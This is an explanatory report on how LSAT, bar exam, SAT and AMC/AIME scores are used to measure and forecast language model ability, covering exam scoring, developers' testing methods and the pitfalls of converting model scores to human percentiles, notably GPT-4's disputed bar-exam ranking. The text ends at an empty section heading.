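# Standardised exam scores as forecasts of language model ability: the LSAT, bar exam, SAT and AMC

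## The exams and how they are scored

Since 2022, AI developers and forecasters have used exams written for people to measure large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of these exams are American, such as the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the bar exam for prospective lawyers, the SAT for college applicants, and the AMC mathematics contests for school students. A developer gives a model the same questions that people face, marks the answers and publishes the score, usually with the share of human test takers who scored lower. Forecasters then try to predict the next model's score, and many readers infer from the score what the model could do in a law office or a mathematics department.

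Language models' LSAT scores have risen sharply. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 149, ahead of 40% of human test takers, and its successor GPT-4 scored 163, ahead of 88%. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight later models on an April 2025 edition of the test. One of them, Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered all 77 questions correctly. The significance of these gains depends on what the questions test, how the scale works and which human test takers the models were compared with.

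### The LSAT

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) sets the LSAT for people applying to law school, mostly in the United States and Canada. The test requires no knowledge of law. It has two scored logical reasoning sections with 25 or 26 questions each and one scored reading comprehension section with 27. Each section lasts 35 minutes, and every question has five answer choices. A logical reasoning question presents a short argument in ordinary language and asks, for instance, which assumption the argument needs or where its flaw lies. According to LawHub's guide for applicants, *What’s in the LSAT?*, the reading section has four sets of questions on dense passages from law, the humanities and the sciences. LSAC uses a fourth, unscored 35-minute section to try out new questions. Applicants also write an argumentative essay, which law schools read but does not affect the score.

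This format dates from August 2024. Before then the test included analytical reasoning, the "logic games" in which test takers order or group people and objects under a set of rules. LSAC replaced that section with a second logical reasoning section. GPT-4's 163 therefore comes from the older exam and Kimi's perfect score from the newer one, though both exams use the same scale.

In the 2024–25 testing year, 124,495 people took the LSAT (Kelly and Morgan, 2026, *LSAT Performance with Regional, Gender, Racial/Ethnic, Repeater, and Accommodation Breakdowns*). The mean score was 152.66, with a standard deviation of about 11, and 49.1% of test takers sat the exam more than once.

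The raw score on the LSAT is the number of correct answers. Every question carries the same weight and wrong answers are not penalised, so guessing is better than leaving a blank. LSAC converts the raw score to a scaled score between 120 and 180, using a table that differs slightly between editions because some are harder than others. If people of equal ability get 60 questions right on one edition and 62 on an easier one, both results convert to the same scaled score. A statistical procedure called equating produces these tables and makes a 160 from one year comparable with a 160 from another.

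A percentile is the percentage of people in a given group who scored lower. For the LSAT, that group is everyone who took the test in the previous three testing years. LawHub's *How Is the LSAT Scored?* contrasts scores with rankings using the example of two people who both score 160, one in February and one in June. The February test taker may rank higher among that month's group than the June test taker does among June's, but their scores represent the same proficiency.

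The top of one conversion table shows all three numbers together. Kaplan's *LSAT Raw Score Conversion* pairs the table for a 75-question edition from May 2020 with percentiles for 2022 to 2025:

| Correct answers (of 75) | Scaled score | Share of test takers who scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| 74–75 | 180 | 99.89% |
| 73 | 179 | 99.80% |
| 72 | 177 | 99.46% |
| 71 | 176 | 99.20% |
| 70 | 174 | 98.44% |

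A raw score of 70 correct answers converts to a scaled score of 174, which is above 98.44% of test takers. Four more correct answers add six scaled points but less than one and a half percentile points. Someone who tracked a model by percentile alone would see almost no progress, although its errors had fallen from five to one. No raw score on this edition converts to 175 or 178, so the outcome of a forecast that depends on one scaled point near the top may depend on the edition's conversion table.

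A score's percentile also changes when the group of people taking the exam changes. Kelly and Morgan put the mean LSAT score at 150.94 in 2018–19, nearly two points lower than it was six years later. As test-takers' scores rise, the same score corresponds to a lower percentile.

### The Uniform Bar Exam

The Uniform Bar Exam (UBE) tests whether law graduates know enough to practise. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) coordinates it, and 41 jurisdictions, most of them US states, used it in 2025. It takes two days and has three parts.

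The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) accounts for half the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE) score. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, lasts six hours and covers seven subjects, including contracts, evidence and constitutional law. The Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) contributes 30% and the Multistate Performance Test (MPT) 20%. JD Advising's *20 Things To Know About The UBE* describes the MEE as six 30-minute essays and the MPT as two 90-minute practical tasks. For each practical task, the candidate receives a file of facts and legal materials and writes a document that a new lawyer might have to produce, such as a memo to a supervisor.

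NCBE scores the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, and each jurisdiction grades its own candidates' writing. NCBE then converts the writing marks to the multiple-choice scale and combines the two parts into a total out of 400, with 200 points from each. NCBE lists pass marks from 260, in states such as Minnesota and Alabama, to 270, in states such as Texas and Massachusetts. A language model with a perfect multiple-choice score would therefore need only 60 to 70 of the 200 writing points to pass, depending on the jurisdiction. A score of 268 passes in New York but not in Texas, so a claim that a model "passed the bar exam" is incomplete without the jurisdiction.

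Comparisons with human candidates are looser on the bar exam than on the LSAT, because the February and July groups differ so much. The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)* reports a mean of 260.0 for the 12,795 people who sat the exam in February 2025 and 285.5 for the 34,090 who sat it in July. Adding up its score distributions shows that a score of 290 beats about 85% of the February group but only about 51% of the July group.

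Between July 2026 and July 2028, most jurisdictions are replacing this form of the exam with the NextGen UBE, which lasts a day and a half and reports scores from 500 to 750. The last sitting of the old exam will be in February 2028, according to NCBE (2026).

### The SAT

The College Board, a non-profit organisation, runs the SAT, which about two million students in each US graduating class take as part of applying to college. Its two sections are Reading and Writing, with 54 questions in 64 minutes, and Math, with 44 questions in 70 minutes. Each section is scored from 200 to 800, and the total score is their sum, from 400 to 1600. Most questions offer four choices, but students must supply their own answers to about a quarter of the Math questions. As on the LSAT, students lose no points for wrong answers.

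The SAT became adaptive when it moved from paper to computer, a change that reached US students in 2024. Each section has two halves, and a student who does well on the first half gets a harder second half. The score depends on which questions the student answered correctly as well as how many, so it can't be calculated from the number of correct answers alone. The SAT scores that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023 predate this change.

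### The AMC, the AIME and the olympiads

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the American Mathematics Competitions, which draw more than 300,000 students, according to MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions*. The two contests most relevant to language models are the AMC 10 and the AMC 12. The AMC 10 is for students in grade 10 and below and leaves out trigonometry and advanced algebra. The AMC 12 covers the whole high school curriculum except calculus. In both, students have 75 minutes to answer 25 multiple-choice questions without a calculator. Both are held every November in two editions, A and B.

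According to AoPS Wiki, a reference site for contest mathematics, a correct answer on the AMC earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing, for a maximum of 150. With five choices, a random guess earns 6 × 1/5 = 1.2 points on average, less than the 1.5 for a blank. A student who can rule out one choice breaks even by guessing (6 × 1/4 = 1.5), and one who can rule out two gains on average. Language models tend to answer every question, so they miss the points a student can get by leaving blanks. An AMC score in the thirties is no sign of mathematical ability, since a blank paper scores 37.5 and a paper of pure guesses averages 30.

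High scorers on either contest go on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit. Guessing is almost useless, so a model's AIME score reflects its ability more closely than its AMC score does, and a computer can still mark the answers instantly. Up to the 2025–26 season, the MAA set its cutoffs so that at least 2.5% of AMC 10 entrants and at least 5% of AMC 12 entrants were invited.

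The two olympiads above the AIME are the USAMO, for students who qualify through the AMC 12, and the USAJMO, for those who qualify through the AMC 10. Both set six problems over two days, with four and a half hours a day, and require full written proofs. MAA's *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026) reports that about the top 11% of AIME participants received invitations in 2026. About 60 of the best students then attend a summer training programme, and further tests select the six who represent the United States at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The change of format matters as much as the rising difficulty, because a model can get full marks on the AIME with correct numbers and faulty reasoning, while USAMO graders read the reasoning.

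The MAA does not equate AMC scores, so they are not adjusted for the difficulty of the paper. Students get six points for each correct answer and partial credit for each blank. Until this season, the MAA compensated for difficulty by changing the score needed to qualify for the AIME. In autumn 2025, students needed 96 on the AMC 12A but 100.5 on the AMC 12B, according to the tutoring company Areteem. *What is the AIME?* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the MAA has fixed the qualifying scores for 2026–27 at 100 on the AMC 10 and 85 on the AMC 12. Forecasting an AMC score therefore partly means forecasting how hard the next paper will be, a problem that equating largely removes for the LSAT.

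### MATH and MMLU

Forecasts about language models often concern MMLU and MATH, two question sets that Dan Hendrycks, Collin Burns and colleagues assembled largely from exam material. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, which has nearly 16,000 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam and the GRE, an entrance test for graduate school. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 problems from the AMC 10, AMC 12, AIME and similar contests. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5 and a short final answer that a program can check.

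Both sets are scored as a plain percentage of correct answers. Unlike the LSAT, they have no scaled score or yearly edition, and no large population has taken them under timed conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a handful of university students on MATH. A computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. These results give a rough sense of scale but cannot be converted into percentiles.

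### Why exams appeal to forecasters

A forecasting question needs an outcome that people on both sides will accept. People could easily disagree about the answer to "Will an AI reason as well as a lawyer by 2027?" "Will a model score at least 170 on an LSAT published after its training?" leaves little room for dispute, because LSAC defined what a 170 means long before anyone considered testing AI on the exam. However, LSAC uses human answers to keep that meaning consistent across editions, so two editions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model.

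Exams also come with human scores for comparison, which AI researchers don't have to pay to collect. Recruiting thousands of motivated people to sit a new AI test would be very expensive, whereas more than 90,000 took the LSAT in every testing year from 2018–19 to 2024–25. Most readers have also sat exams themselves, and many know someone who dreaded the bar, so a bar exam result means something to them and makes news in a way that a percentage on MMLU does not. Readers interpret that result by what it would indicate about a person, but it may not indicate the same thing about a model.

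Language models may have read old exam papers, including the answers, during training, and new editions help with this problem. The AMC produces new questions every November, and LSAC discloses one past LSAT a year. Ku used the April 2025 test because it came out after all eight models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their main training data ends.

Exams are attractive because they are stable, but they may not stay so over a forecast of several years. The UBE, for example, will no longer exist in 2029, so a 2025 question about a model's score that year has no exam to refer to. Models have also reached the top of the scales. The five strongest models on Ku's April 2025 test all answered between 74 and 77 of the 77 questions correctly, so one or two questions decide which model looks best. Kimi K2 Thinking came first with its perfect paper, but on a larger set of 1,037 questions from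 ten older LSATs it scored 97.2%, behind GPT-5's 98.8%.

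## How developers give exams to models and what they have reported

A person who sits the LSAT gets a question paper, a time limit and one attempt. Before a language model can take it, someone has to convert the paper to text, write instructions, decide how many attempts the model gets and choose how to extract its answers. The developers who report the scores usually make these choices themselves. An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes OpenAI's choices step by step, including the mistakes.

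### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

The GPT-4 Technical Report came out with the model in March 2023 and lists 34 exam results, from the bar exam to a sommelier theory exam. OpenAI took the questions from the latest publicly available official past papers, or from commercial practice books for 2022 and 2023. It did not train GPT-4 specifically for any of these exams.

For almost every multiple-choice exam, OpenAI collected two exam papers. Its researchers tried out instructions and settings on the first, then ran the model once on the second, "held-out" paper and reported that score. The fresh paper matters because the best result from twenty versions of the instructions on one paper is partly luck. OpenAI had no spare paper for a biology olympiad or a set of medical self-assessment questions, so it ran each of those once, using the method that had worked on the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam,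 which American school students take for university credit.

OpenAI's multiple-choice prompts (the text given to the model) began with solved questions from a similar exam, each with an explanation followed by the correct letter. This is called few-shot prompting. In the example that OpenAI published, for AP Art History, five solved questions come before the real one, and GPT-4 continued the text with its own explanation and then a letter. The explanation could be up to 512 tokens (word fragments) long, or a little under 400 words. The solved questions lead the model to reason before it chooses, and they show it a fixed format so that a program can find the letter.

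A language model's answers depend partly on chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token. OpenAI used a temperature of 0.3 for the multiple-choice explanations and 0.6 for written answers, so a second run of the same exam could have produced a different score. OpenAI ran each held-out exam only once, so its table doesn't show how much scores vary between runs.

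OpenAI ran each written question only once, using its best guess at the settings, because the need for human graders made repeated trials too slow. Where the quality of the writing counted, as in the AP English exams, the SAT essay and the GRE, one or two contractors experienced in grading such essays marked the answers. The prompt for these essays included a top-scoring GRE essay to encourage GPT-4 to write at length. OpenAI marked the more technical answers against the official published guidelines.

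GPT-4 could take images as input, unlike GPT-3.5. When a multiple-choice question had a diagram, the text-only models got a placeholder with a meaningless file name. On AP Statistics, they often replied that the question could not be answered without the graph. Text-only scores on such exams are therefore a minimum estimate of the models' ability. For questions that required written answers, OpenAI's staff described each diagram in words.

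OpenAI also reported two faults in its code. The first cut off the models' answers on the AMC 10 and AMC 12, so OpenAI fixed it and reran both held-out exams. The second, found after testing, was an inconsistency in how the code collected multiple-choice answers. For most of GPT-4's exams, it took the letter directly from the model's explanation. For the rest, and for all of GPT-3.5's exams, it fed the explanation back to the model and had it choose a letter at temperature 0. OpenAI believed this made very little difference but published no comparison. GPT-4's essays came from a version about a week older than the one that answered the multiple-choice questions.

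### The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores

These results are nearly four years old and now matter mainly as history.

| Exam | Maximum | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 400 | 213 | 298 |
| LSAT | 180 | 149 | 163 |
| SAT Math | 800 | 590 | 700 |
| AMC 10 | 150 | 36 | 30 |
| AMC 12 | 150 | 30 | 60 |

OpenAI gave a human percentile with each of these scores and checked whether the questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data. Other researchers later disputed the bar exam percentile.

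The ability to read diagrams explains little of the gain on SAT Math, since GPT-4 scored 690 without images. The AMC results are harder to interpret. On the AMC 10, GPT-4 got five of 25 questions right, only one fewer than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On the harder AMC 12, GPT-4 got ten right and GPT-3.5 got five.

Luck can change scores a lot on papers this short. A model with a 30% chance of answering each question correctly will score 45 on average, but about one time in five it will score 30 or less, and about one time in five 60 or more. GPT-4's two results could therefore reflect the same modest ability on both papers. A forecaster who extended the trend in AMC 10 scores would have predicted a decline, just before models began to improve quickly at contest mathematics.

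### The bar exam

Outside collaborators ran the bar exam for OpenAI. Two of them, the legal scholars Michael Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz, had already tested GPT-3.5 on the exam's multiple-choice half in late 2022. For *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), they gave the model an official practice exam 107 times, varying the settings and using seven types of prompt. Some prompts asked for a single letter, others for a letter with an explanation, and the most successful asked for the model's top three choices in order.

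With the best prompt and settings, GPT-3.5 got 50.3% right. Guessing would give 25%, and human candidates averaged 68%. The model came close to people on evidence law (63% against 65%) and fell far behind on criminal law (35% against 71%). The right answer was among its first two choices 71% of the time. Changing the temperature made little difference, and extra training on 200 practice questions made the model worse. Bommarito and Katz thought it quite possible that a model would pass within 18 months, and GPT-4 passed in under three months.

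The 50.3% was the best result from many combinations, and the researchers measured it on the same practice paper they had used to choose among them. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) later advised readers to look instead at the 42–46% in the earlier study's detailed tables. The same version of GPT-3.5 averaged 45.1% on a newer practice paper. Choosing the best run had added about five percentage points. OpenAI's held-out papers were meant to avoid a similar problem.

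To test GPT-4, Katz and Bommarito worked with Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo of Casetext, a legal software company, and covered all three parts of the exam. They ran the multiple-choice questions three times for each set of prompts and settings, marked the answers by computer and averaged the results. GPT-4 got 75.7% right and ChatGPT, which ran on a version of GPT-3.5, got 49.2%.

The written parts came from the real July 2022 exam, but the researchers changed the format. They had noticed that the models wrote fuller answers when shown one part of a question at a time, so they split each essay question into its parts and reworded each part as a complete sentence. In the practical tasks, they put the instructions after the case file and legal materials, and again asked for one part at a time. The first task, a family law memo, had four parts, so they ran the model four times. A human candidate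 gets the whole task at once and has to organise a single answer to it.

Two of the four authors, a tenured law professor and a practising lawyer, graded the answers together. They compared each answer with good human answers that state bars had published, debated each mark and tried to err on the strict side. They also showed samples to colleagues, who gave marks as high or higher. Because the two graders agreed on each mark jointly, there are no independent sets of marks to compare. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the practical tasks, while ChatGPT averaged 3.0 on the essays and 2.8 on the practical tasks. GPT-4 was weakest on civil procedure. It also miscalculated how to distribute the assets of an invalid trust and misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, a notoriously difficult property rule.

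The total came to 297 points: 157 for the multiple-choice questions, 84 for the essays and 56 for the practical tasks. (OpenAI's table lists 298.) The essay and practical-task figures are each 70% of the points available, because the writing scored 4.2 out of 6. The real exam scales writing marks using the results of human candidates.

GPT-4's pass does not depend much on the graders, so it is much more certain than the exact total. With 157 points from the rest of the exam, GPT-4 needed 113 of the 200 writing points to reach 270, the pass mark in Texas. Under the paper's conversion method, that requires an average mark of 3.4 out of 6. GPT-4 would have failed only if the graders had marked its answers too generously by an average of 0.8 marks.

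The team also had a stake in the outcome, because Casetext had recently launched a legal assistant that ran on GPT-4, according to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023). *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critical study of language models in legal practice, objected that GPT-4 had passed once and that nobody had replicated the experiment. The team did publish the model's answers and their marks, so anyone can regrade the written half.

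### Exam results in 2024

A year later, Anthropic tested its Claude 3 models on several of the same exams and reported the results in *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). This is a model card, a document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results. Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the three models, got 85% on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, nine percentage points more than GPT-4. It scored 161 on the LSAT, two points below GPT-4. It scored 72 on the AMC 10 and 63 on the AMC 12.

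The bar exam comparison is fairly close because both teams used practice material that NCBE released in 2021, but their prompts differed. Anthropic had Opus reason step by step before answering, while Katz and colleagues followed the prompt styles of their GPT-3.5 study as far as they could.

The AMC comparison is looser because Anthropic used the 2023 papers, while OpenAI's scores were on the 2022 papers, which may have been easier or harder. Anthropic reduced the effect of luck by using both editions of the AMC 10 and the AMC 12 and having the models answer every question five times. It then multiplied the overall share of correct answers by 150. One result looks odd. Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle-sized model, scored 24 on the AMC 10 and 27 on the AMC 12, below the average for random guessing, while Haiku, the smallest, scored 54 and 48. Anthropic did not explain this. The marking program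 may have failed to read some of Sonnet's answers, which would be indistinguishable from wrong answers in the final table.

Meta took a different approach that July, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It tested its own models and its competitors' on four past LSATs, eight SAT practice papers and a range of other exams, leaving out every question with an image. It reported most results as the percentage of correct answers, with a margin of error. On the LSAT, its largest model, Llama 3 405B, got 81.1% right, plus or minus 3.8 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 80.0% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 77.4%, with margins of about four points each. These ranges overlap, so the models' order could easily change on another set of papers. Margins of this size are typical for about 400 questions. On AP Physics, where Meta had far fewer questions, the margin for Llama 3 405B was 13.5 points.

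The three developers' LSAT results show how little their methods had in common:

| Model | Papers | Score reported as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 1 | scaled score | 163 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 3 | average scaled score | 161 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 4 | percentage correct | 81.1% |

GPT-4 scored 163 on the LSAT with 76 correct answers out of 100, so Llama's 81.1% would probably convert to a somewhat higher score, but the exact figure depends on the conversion tables for the four exam papers Meta used. Llama 3 405B got 94.9% on SAT Math without the questions that use diagrams, so this isn't a result on the full test that students take.

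### Attempts, prompts and tools

The largest differences in method concern how many attempts a model gets. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI said that the best models now did so well on MATH, the set of contest problems, that it no longer separated them. It turned to the 2024 AIME and reported three scores for o1:

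- With one attempt at each problem, o1 averaged 11.1 out of 15, or 74%.
- When OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, the score rose to 12.5, or 83%.
- When a trained scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts at each problem, it reached 13.9, or 93%.

OpenAI's statement that o1 would place among the top 500 students in the United States rests on the 1,000-attempt figure, but a student hands in only one answer to each problem. The figure is still informative because it shows what the model can do with far more computing, while the 74% shows how it does with one attempt per problem.

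The same announcement put GPT-4o, the older model, at 12%, while a table at the end gives 9.3% for a single attempt and 13.4% for the most common answer among 64 attempts. o1 scored several times higher than all of these figures, so the differences don't affect the main finding. Choices of method matter much more when one model leads another by a few points.

Prompts can produce gaps of that size. For the MATH problems, Anthropic's card lists GPT-4 at 52.9% with four worked examples in the prompt and 42.5% with none, although the two figures come from different teams. Opus got 61% with four examples, and 73.7% when Anthropic took the most common of 32 answers. The online forum post *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* drew attention to a footnote in Anthropic's launch announcement, where Anthropic noted that engineers had tuned the prompts for a newer version of GPT-4 and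 reported higher scores than those in its comparison. Developers put much more effort into finding good prompts for their own models than for a competitor's, and often just copy the competitor's published figure.

This problem seems to shrink as models approach full marks. In the 2026 study in which a model got a perfect LSAT score, Ku changed the prompts, shuffled the answer choices and sampled several responses, and none of these changes made a meaningful difference.

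Tools also complicate the comparison of scores. In August 2025, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-5* that the model scored 94.6% on the 2025 AIME without tools. GPT-5 Pro, a more powerful version, scored 100% when it could write and run Python programs, according to The Day After AI's *OpenAI GPT-5 Pro Scores 100% on AIME 2025 Math Exam*. A short program can solve some AIME problems by searching through all the possible answers, whereas students are not allowed to use even a calculator.

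Repeated tests of one model on one exam can also disagree. The evaluation company LayerLens reported a score of 96.7% on the 2025 AIME in *GPT-5 on AIME 2025* and 90.0% in *GPT-5 (high) on AIME 2025*. The lower score came from the "high" setting, which makes the model reason for longer and would be expected to raise the score. The percentages match 29 and 27 correct answers out of the 30 questions in a year's two AIME papers, a difference of two. OpenAI itself reported 94.6%. A forecasting question that asked whether GPT-5 would reach 95% would have had a different answer depending on which score counted.

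### The exams drop out of developers' reports

OpenAI also included the LSAT in a chart of exam results when it launched o1. The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Unhobbles o1, Epitomizing the Relentless Pace of AI Progress* (2024) reported that o1 had answered almost all the LSAT questions correctly, which it estimated would put the model in the 98th or 99th percentile. A score that high leaves little room to measure further improvement with the exam.

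Anthropic had begun to move away from standardised tests by then. Its March 2024 model card had a section on them, but the June *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*, which covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet, left that section out. The *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* added OSWorld, which tests whether a model can complete tasks on a computer by looking at screenshots. The new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of the tasks, or 22% when Anthropic allowed it more steps, compared with 72.36% for people. Models therefore had plenty of room to improve on OSWorld, which was no longer true of the LSAT. The number of steps allowed affected OSWorld scores much as the number of attempts affects AIME scores.

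The longer documents that developers now publish with their models also deal with preventing harm. This is the main subject of Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, which covers, for example, the risks of letting a model use a computer and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

The AIME stayed in the headlines longer than the other exams in this family because it was hard enough to separate models until 2025. OpenAI still featured it prominently at the launch of GPT-5, beside SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, and HealthBench, which tests their answers to medical questions. OpenAI's companion announcement for programmers, *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025), led with two coding tests.

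By 2026 developers were describing models largely by the work they do. Anthropic (2026) introduced Claude Sonnet 5.5 as strongest at well-defined everyday tasks, fixing bugs, and producing documents, slides and spreadsheets. The tests for Claude Mythos Preview, released earlier that year, included SWE-bench and CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. *Section 6*, an online digest of that model's results, describes how Anthropic checked whether the model had memorised the answers. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro because many of the test's images were in the training data. LSAT or bar exam scores may still appear deep in a long system card, but developers no longer use them to introduce a model.

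The newer tests are closer to the work that people want models to do, but forecasters who use them lose the LSAT's human comparison group and fixed scale. Developers can also vary how a model works through these tests, and with what tools, more freely than they can with a multiple-choice exam.

Academics have kept giving models exams. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) describes a trial at the University of Maryland, where law professors had OpenAI's models take their final exams and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. In 2025, o3's grades ranged from A+ to B. A year later, GPT-5.5's ranged from A+ to B+, though it may have done worse than o3 on some measures. Eight exams are too few to show a decline, especially when the questions and students change every year.

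## Converting a model's score into a human percentile

Few people know whether 298 is a good score on the bar exam, so developers usually publish a percentile with the score. The percentile can depend as much on the comparison group as on the score. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 earned a 4 out of 5 on the AP exams in both chemistry and Calculus BC. That grade fell between the 71st and 88th percentiles in chemistry but only between the 43rd and 59th in calculus, because 41% of Calculus BC students get a 5, compared with 12% in chemistry.

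### Why small gains can move a model a long way

Human scores bunch together around the average, so gaining a point in the middle of the scale moves a test taker past far more people than gaining one near the top. NCBE's *The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE)* gives the distribution for the bar exam's multiple-choice half. In July 2025 scores ran from 46 to 189, but about two-thirds of the 46,959 test takers scored between 125 and 160. Rising from 140 to 150 would move a candidate past about 21% of the group, compared with only 4% for rising from 170 to 180. The State Bar of California's *General Bar Exam Score Percentile Table* shows the same pattern for July 2024, with 70 points between the 5th and 10th percentiles and 66 points between the 45th and 60th.

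ChatGPT scored 116 on the multiple-choice half and GPT-4 scored 157. Those scores would be higher than about 8% and 77% of the July 2025 test takers' scores, respectively. The difference between the models is about a fifth of the 200-point scale, but more than two-thirds of the test takers scored within that range.

Percentiles can make steady progress look like a sudden leap. Suppose the first model in a series scores 100 points and each later one scores 15 more than the last. Against the same July group, they would rank at about the 1st, 7th, 25th, 53rd, 83rd and 98th percentiles. A forecaster who saw only the first two ranks would probably expect slow progress, while one who saw only the middle ranks might think the models had improved dramatically.

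### GPT-4's 90th percentile on the bar exam

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and newspapers widely repeated the figure. OpenAI's report gives sources for its other percentiles but not for this one. The most likely source is a footnote in the first draft of the study by Katz and colleagues, who ran the exam. The footnote mentions an online percentile chart that places GPT-4's score close to the 90th percentile.

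NCBE doesn't publish official percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam, but Illinois published percentile charts for its own, similar exam until it adopted the uniform one in July 2019. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2023) pointed out that a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile on the Illinois chart for February 2019, and objected to the choice of that month.

Most people who take the bar exam in February have failed it before. Repeaters made up 71% of candidates nationwide in February 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026), but only about 23% in July 2025 (NCBE, 2025). Repeaters do much worse than first-time takers. In Illinois, 84% of first-time takers passed in July 2025, compared with 30% of repeaters (The Bar Examiner, *First-Time Exam Takers and Repeaters in 2025*, 2026).

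First-time takers in February are also weaker than those in July. Reshetar (2022), NCBE's director of assessment and research, reports that first-time takers averaged 135.6 on the multiple-choice half in February 2019 and 145.1 that July. Some of the February group had put off the exam or graduated late.

NCBE equates scores by repeating some questions from one sitting to the next, but this doesn't remove this difference. GPT-4's score would be 298 in either month, but its percentile would be higher in February because the candidates are weaker.

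Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile against several groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February 2019 | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois, July 2018 | 68th–69th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd–63rd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

The ranges in the first column of figures come from small differences between the preprint and the published article and, in the last row, between the article's summary and its detailed results. Near the middle of the distribution, one exam point corresponds to slightly more than one percentile point, so even the choice between 297 and 298 as GPT-4's total affects its percentile.

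No public score distribution existed for first-time takers, so Martínez estimated one. He assumed that their multiple-choice scores were normally distributed around their average of 143.8, with the same spread as the scores of all July takers. Because NCBE scales the written marks to match the multiple-choice scores, he used the same distribution for both halves. For the exam as a whole, he inferred the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate.

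A standard deviation of about 18 points reproduces Martínez's results for the two halves. GPT-4's written score of 140 is 3.8 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, below the average, and 42% of a normal curve lies below that score. To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135, which is half of the most common pass mark, 270. This removes the lowest 31% of the curve and leaves 69%. About 10 of those 69 percentage points lie below GPT-4's score, which puts it at the 15th percentile.

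That last figure is probably a little low, because Martínez's method leaves out people who pass with a written score below 135 by making up for it on the multiple-choice half. If scores on the two halves have a correlation of about 0.7, including these people would lift GPT-4 to roughly the 20th percentile. The estimates for first-time takers are too high, because they use 143.8, the average for both sittings in 2019. Using the July average of 145.1 would put GPT-4's total nearer the 59th percentile. Neither correction brings it near the 90th. NCBE's multiple-choice distributions for 2025 also support Martínez's point about February, since GPT-4's multiple-choice score of 157 would beat about 95% of February's candidates but only about 77% of July's.

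GPT-3.5's rank was also too high. OpenAI put it at about the 10th percentile on the bar exam, but Martínez estimated about the 2nd among first-time takers. By his figures, GPT-4 ranked 60 percentile points above GPT-3.5, compared with 80 by OpenAI's. The 60-point gap is still larger than the 48-point gap on the LSAT.

### Prompts, effort and the choice of group

Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice test, running it 50 times with the original prompts and several temperature settings. GPT-4 got 75.6% right, almost exactly the 75.7% that Katz and colleagues had reported. He then tried two new prompts. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. These results convert to scores of about 150 and 164, which rank at the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time takers. The better prompt therefore gained about 17 questions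 out of 200 and raised the model's rank by 23 percentile points.

The best comparison group depends on what the forecaster wants to know. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez recommends first-time takers or, if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with lawyers, people who passed.

Even those comparisons may favour the model, because bar exam candidates have little reason to aim far above the pass mark. The New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* reports an analogy with a military fitness test, in which a recruit who has to run a mile in seven minutes may not train to run it any faster. LSAT percentiles have less of this problem, since law schools take higher scores into account in admissions.

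Katz and Bommarito defended the 90th percentile as conservative, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They said they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither reason addresses the objection to using February results. The pandemic argument doesn't work for July, because NCBE's average multiple-choice score rose from 139.5 in July 2018 to 140.3 in July 2022. It is stronger for February, when the average fell from 134.0 in 2019 to 131.1 in 2023.

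### Doubts about the written score

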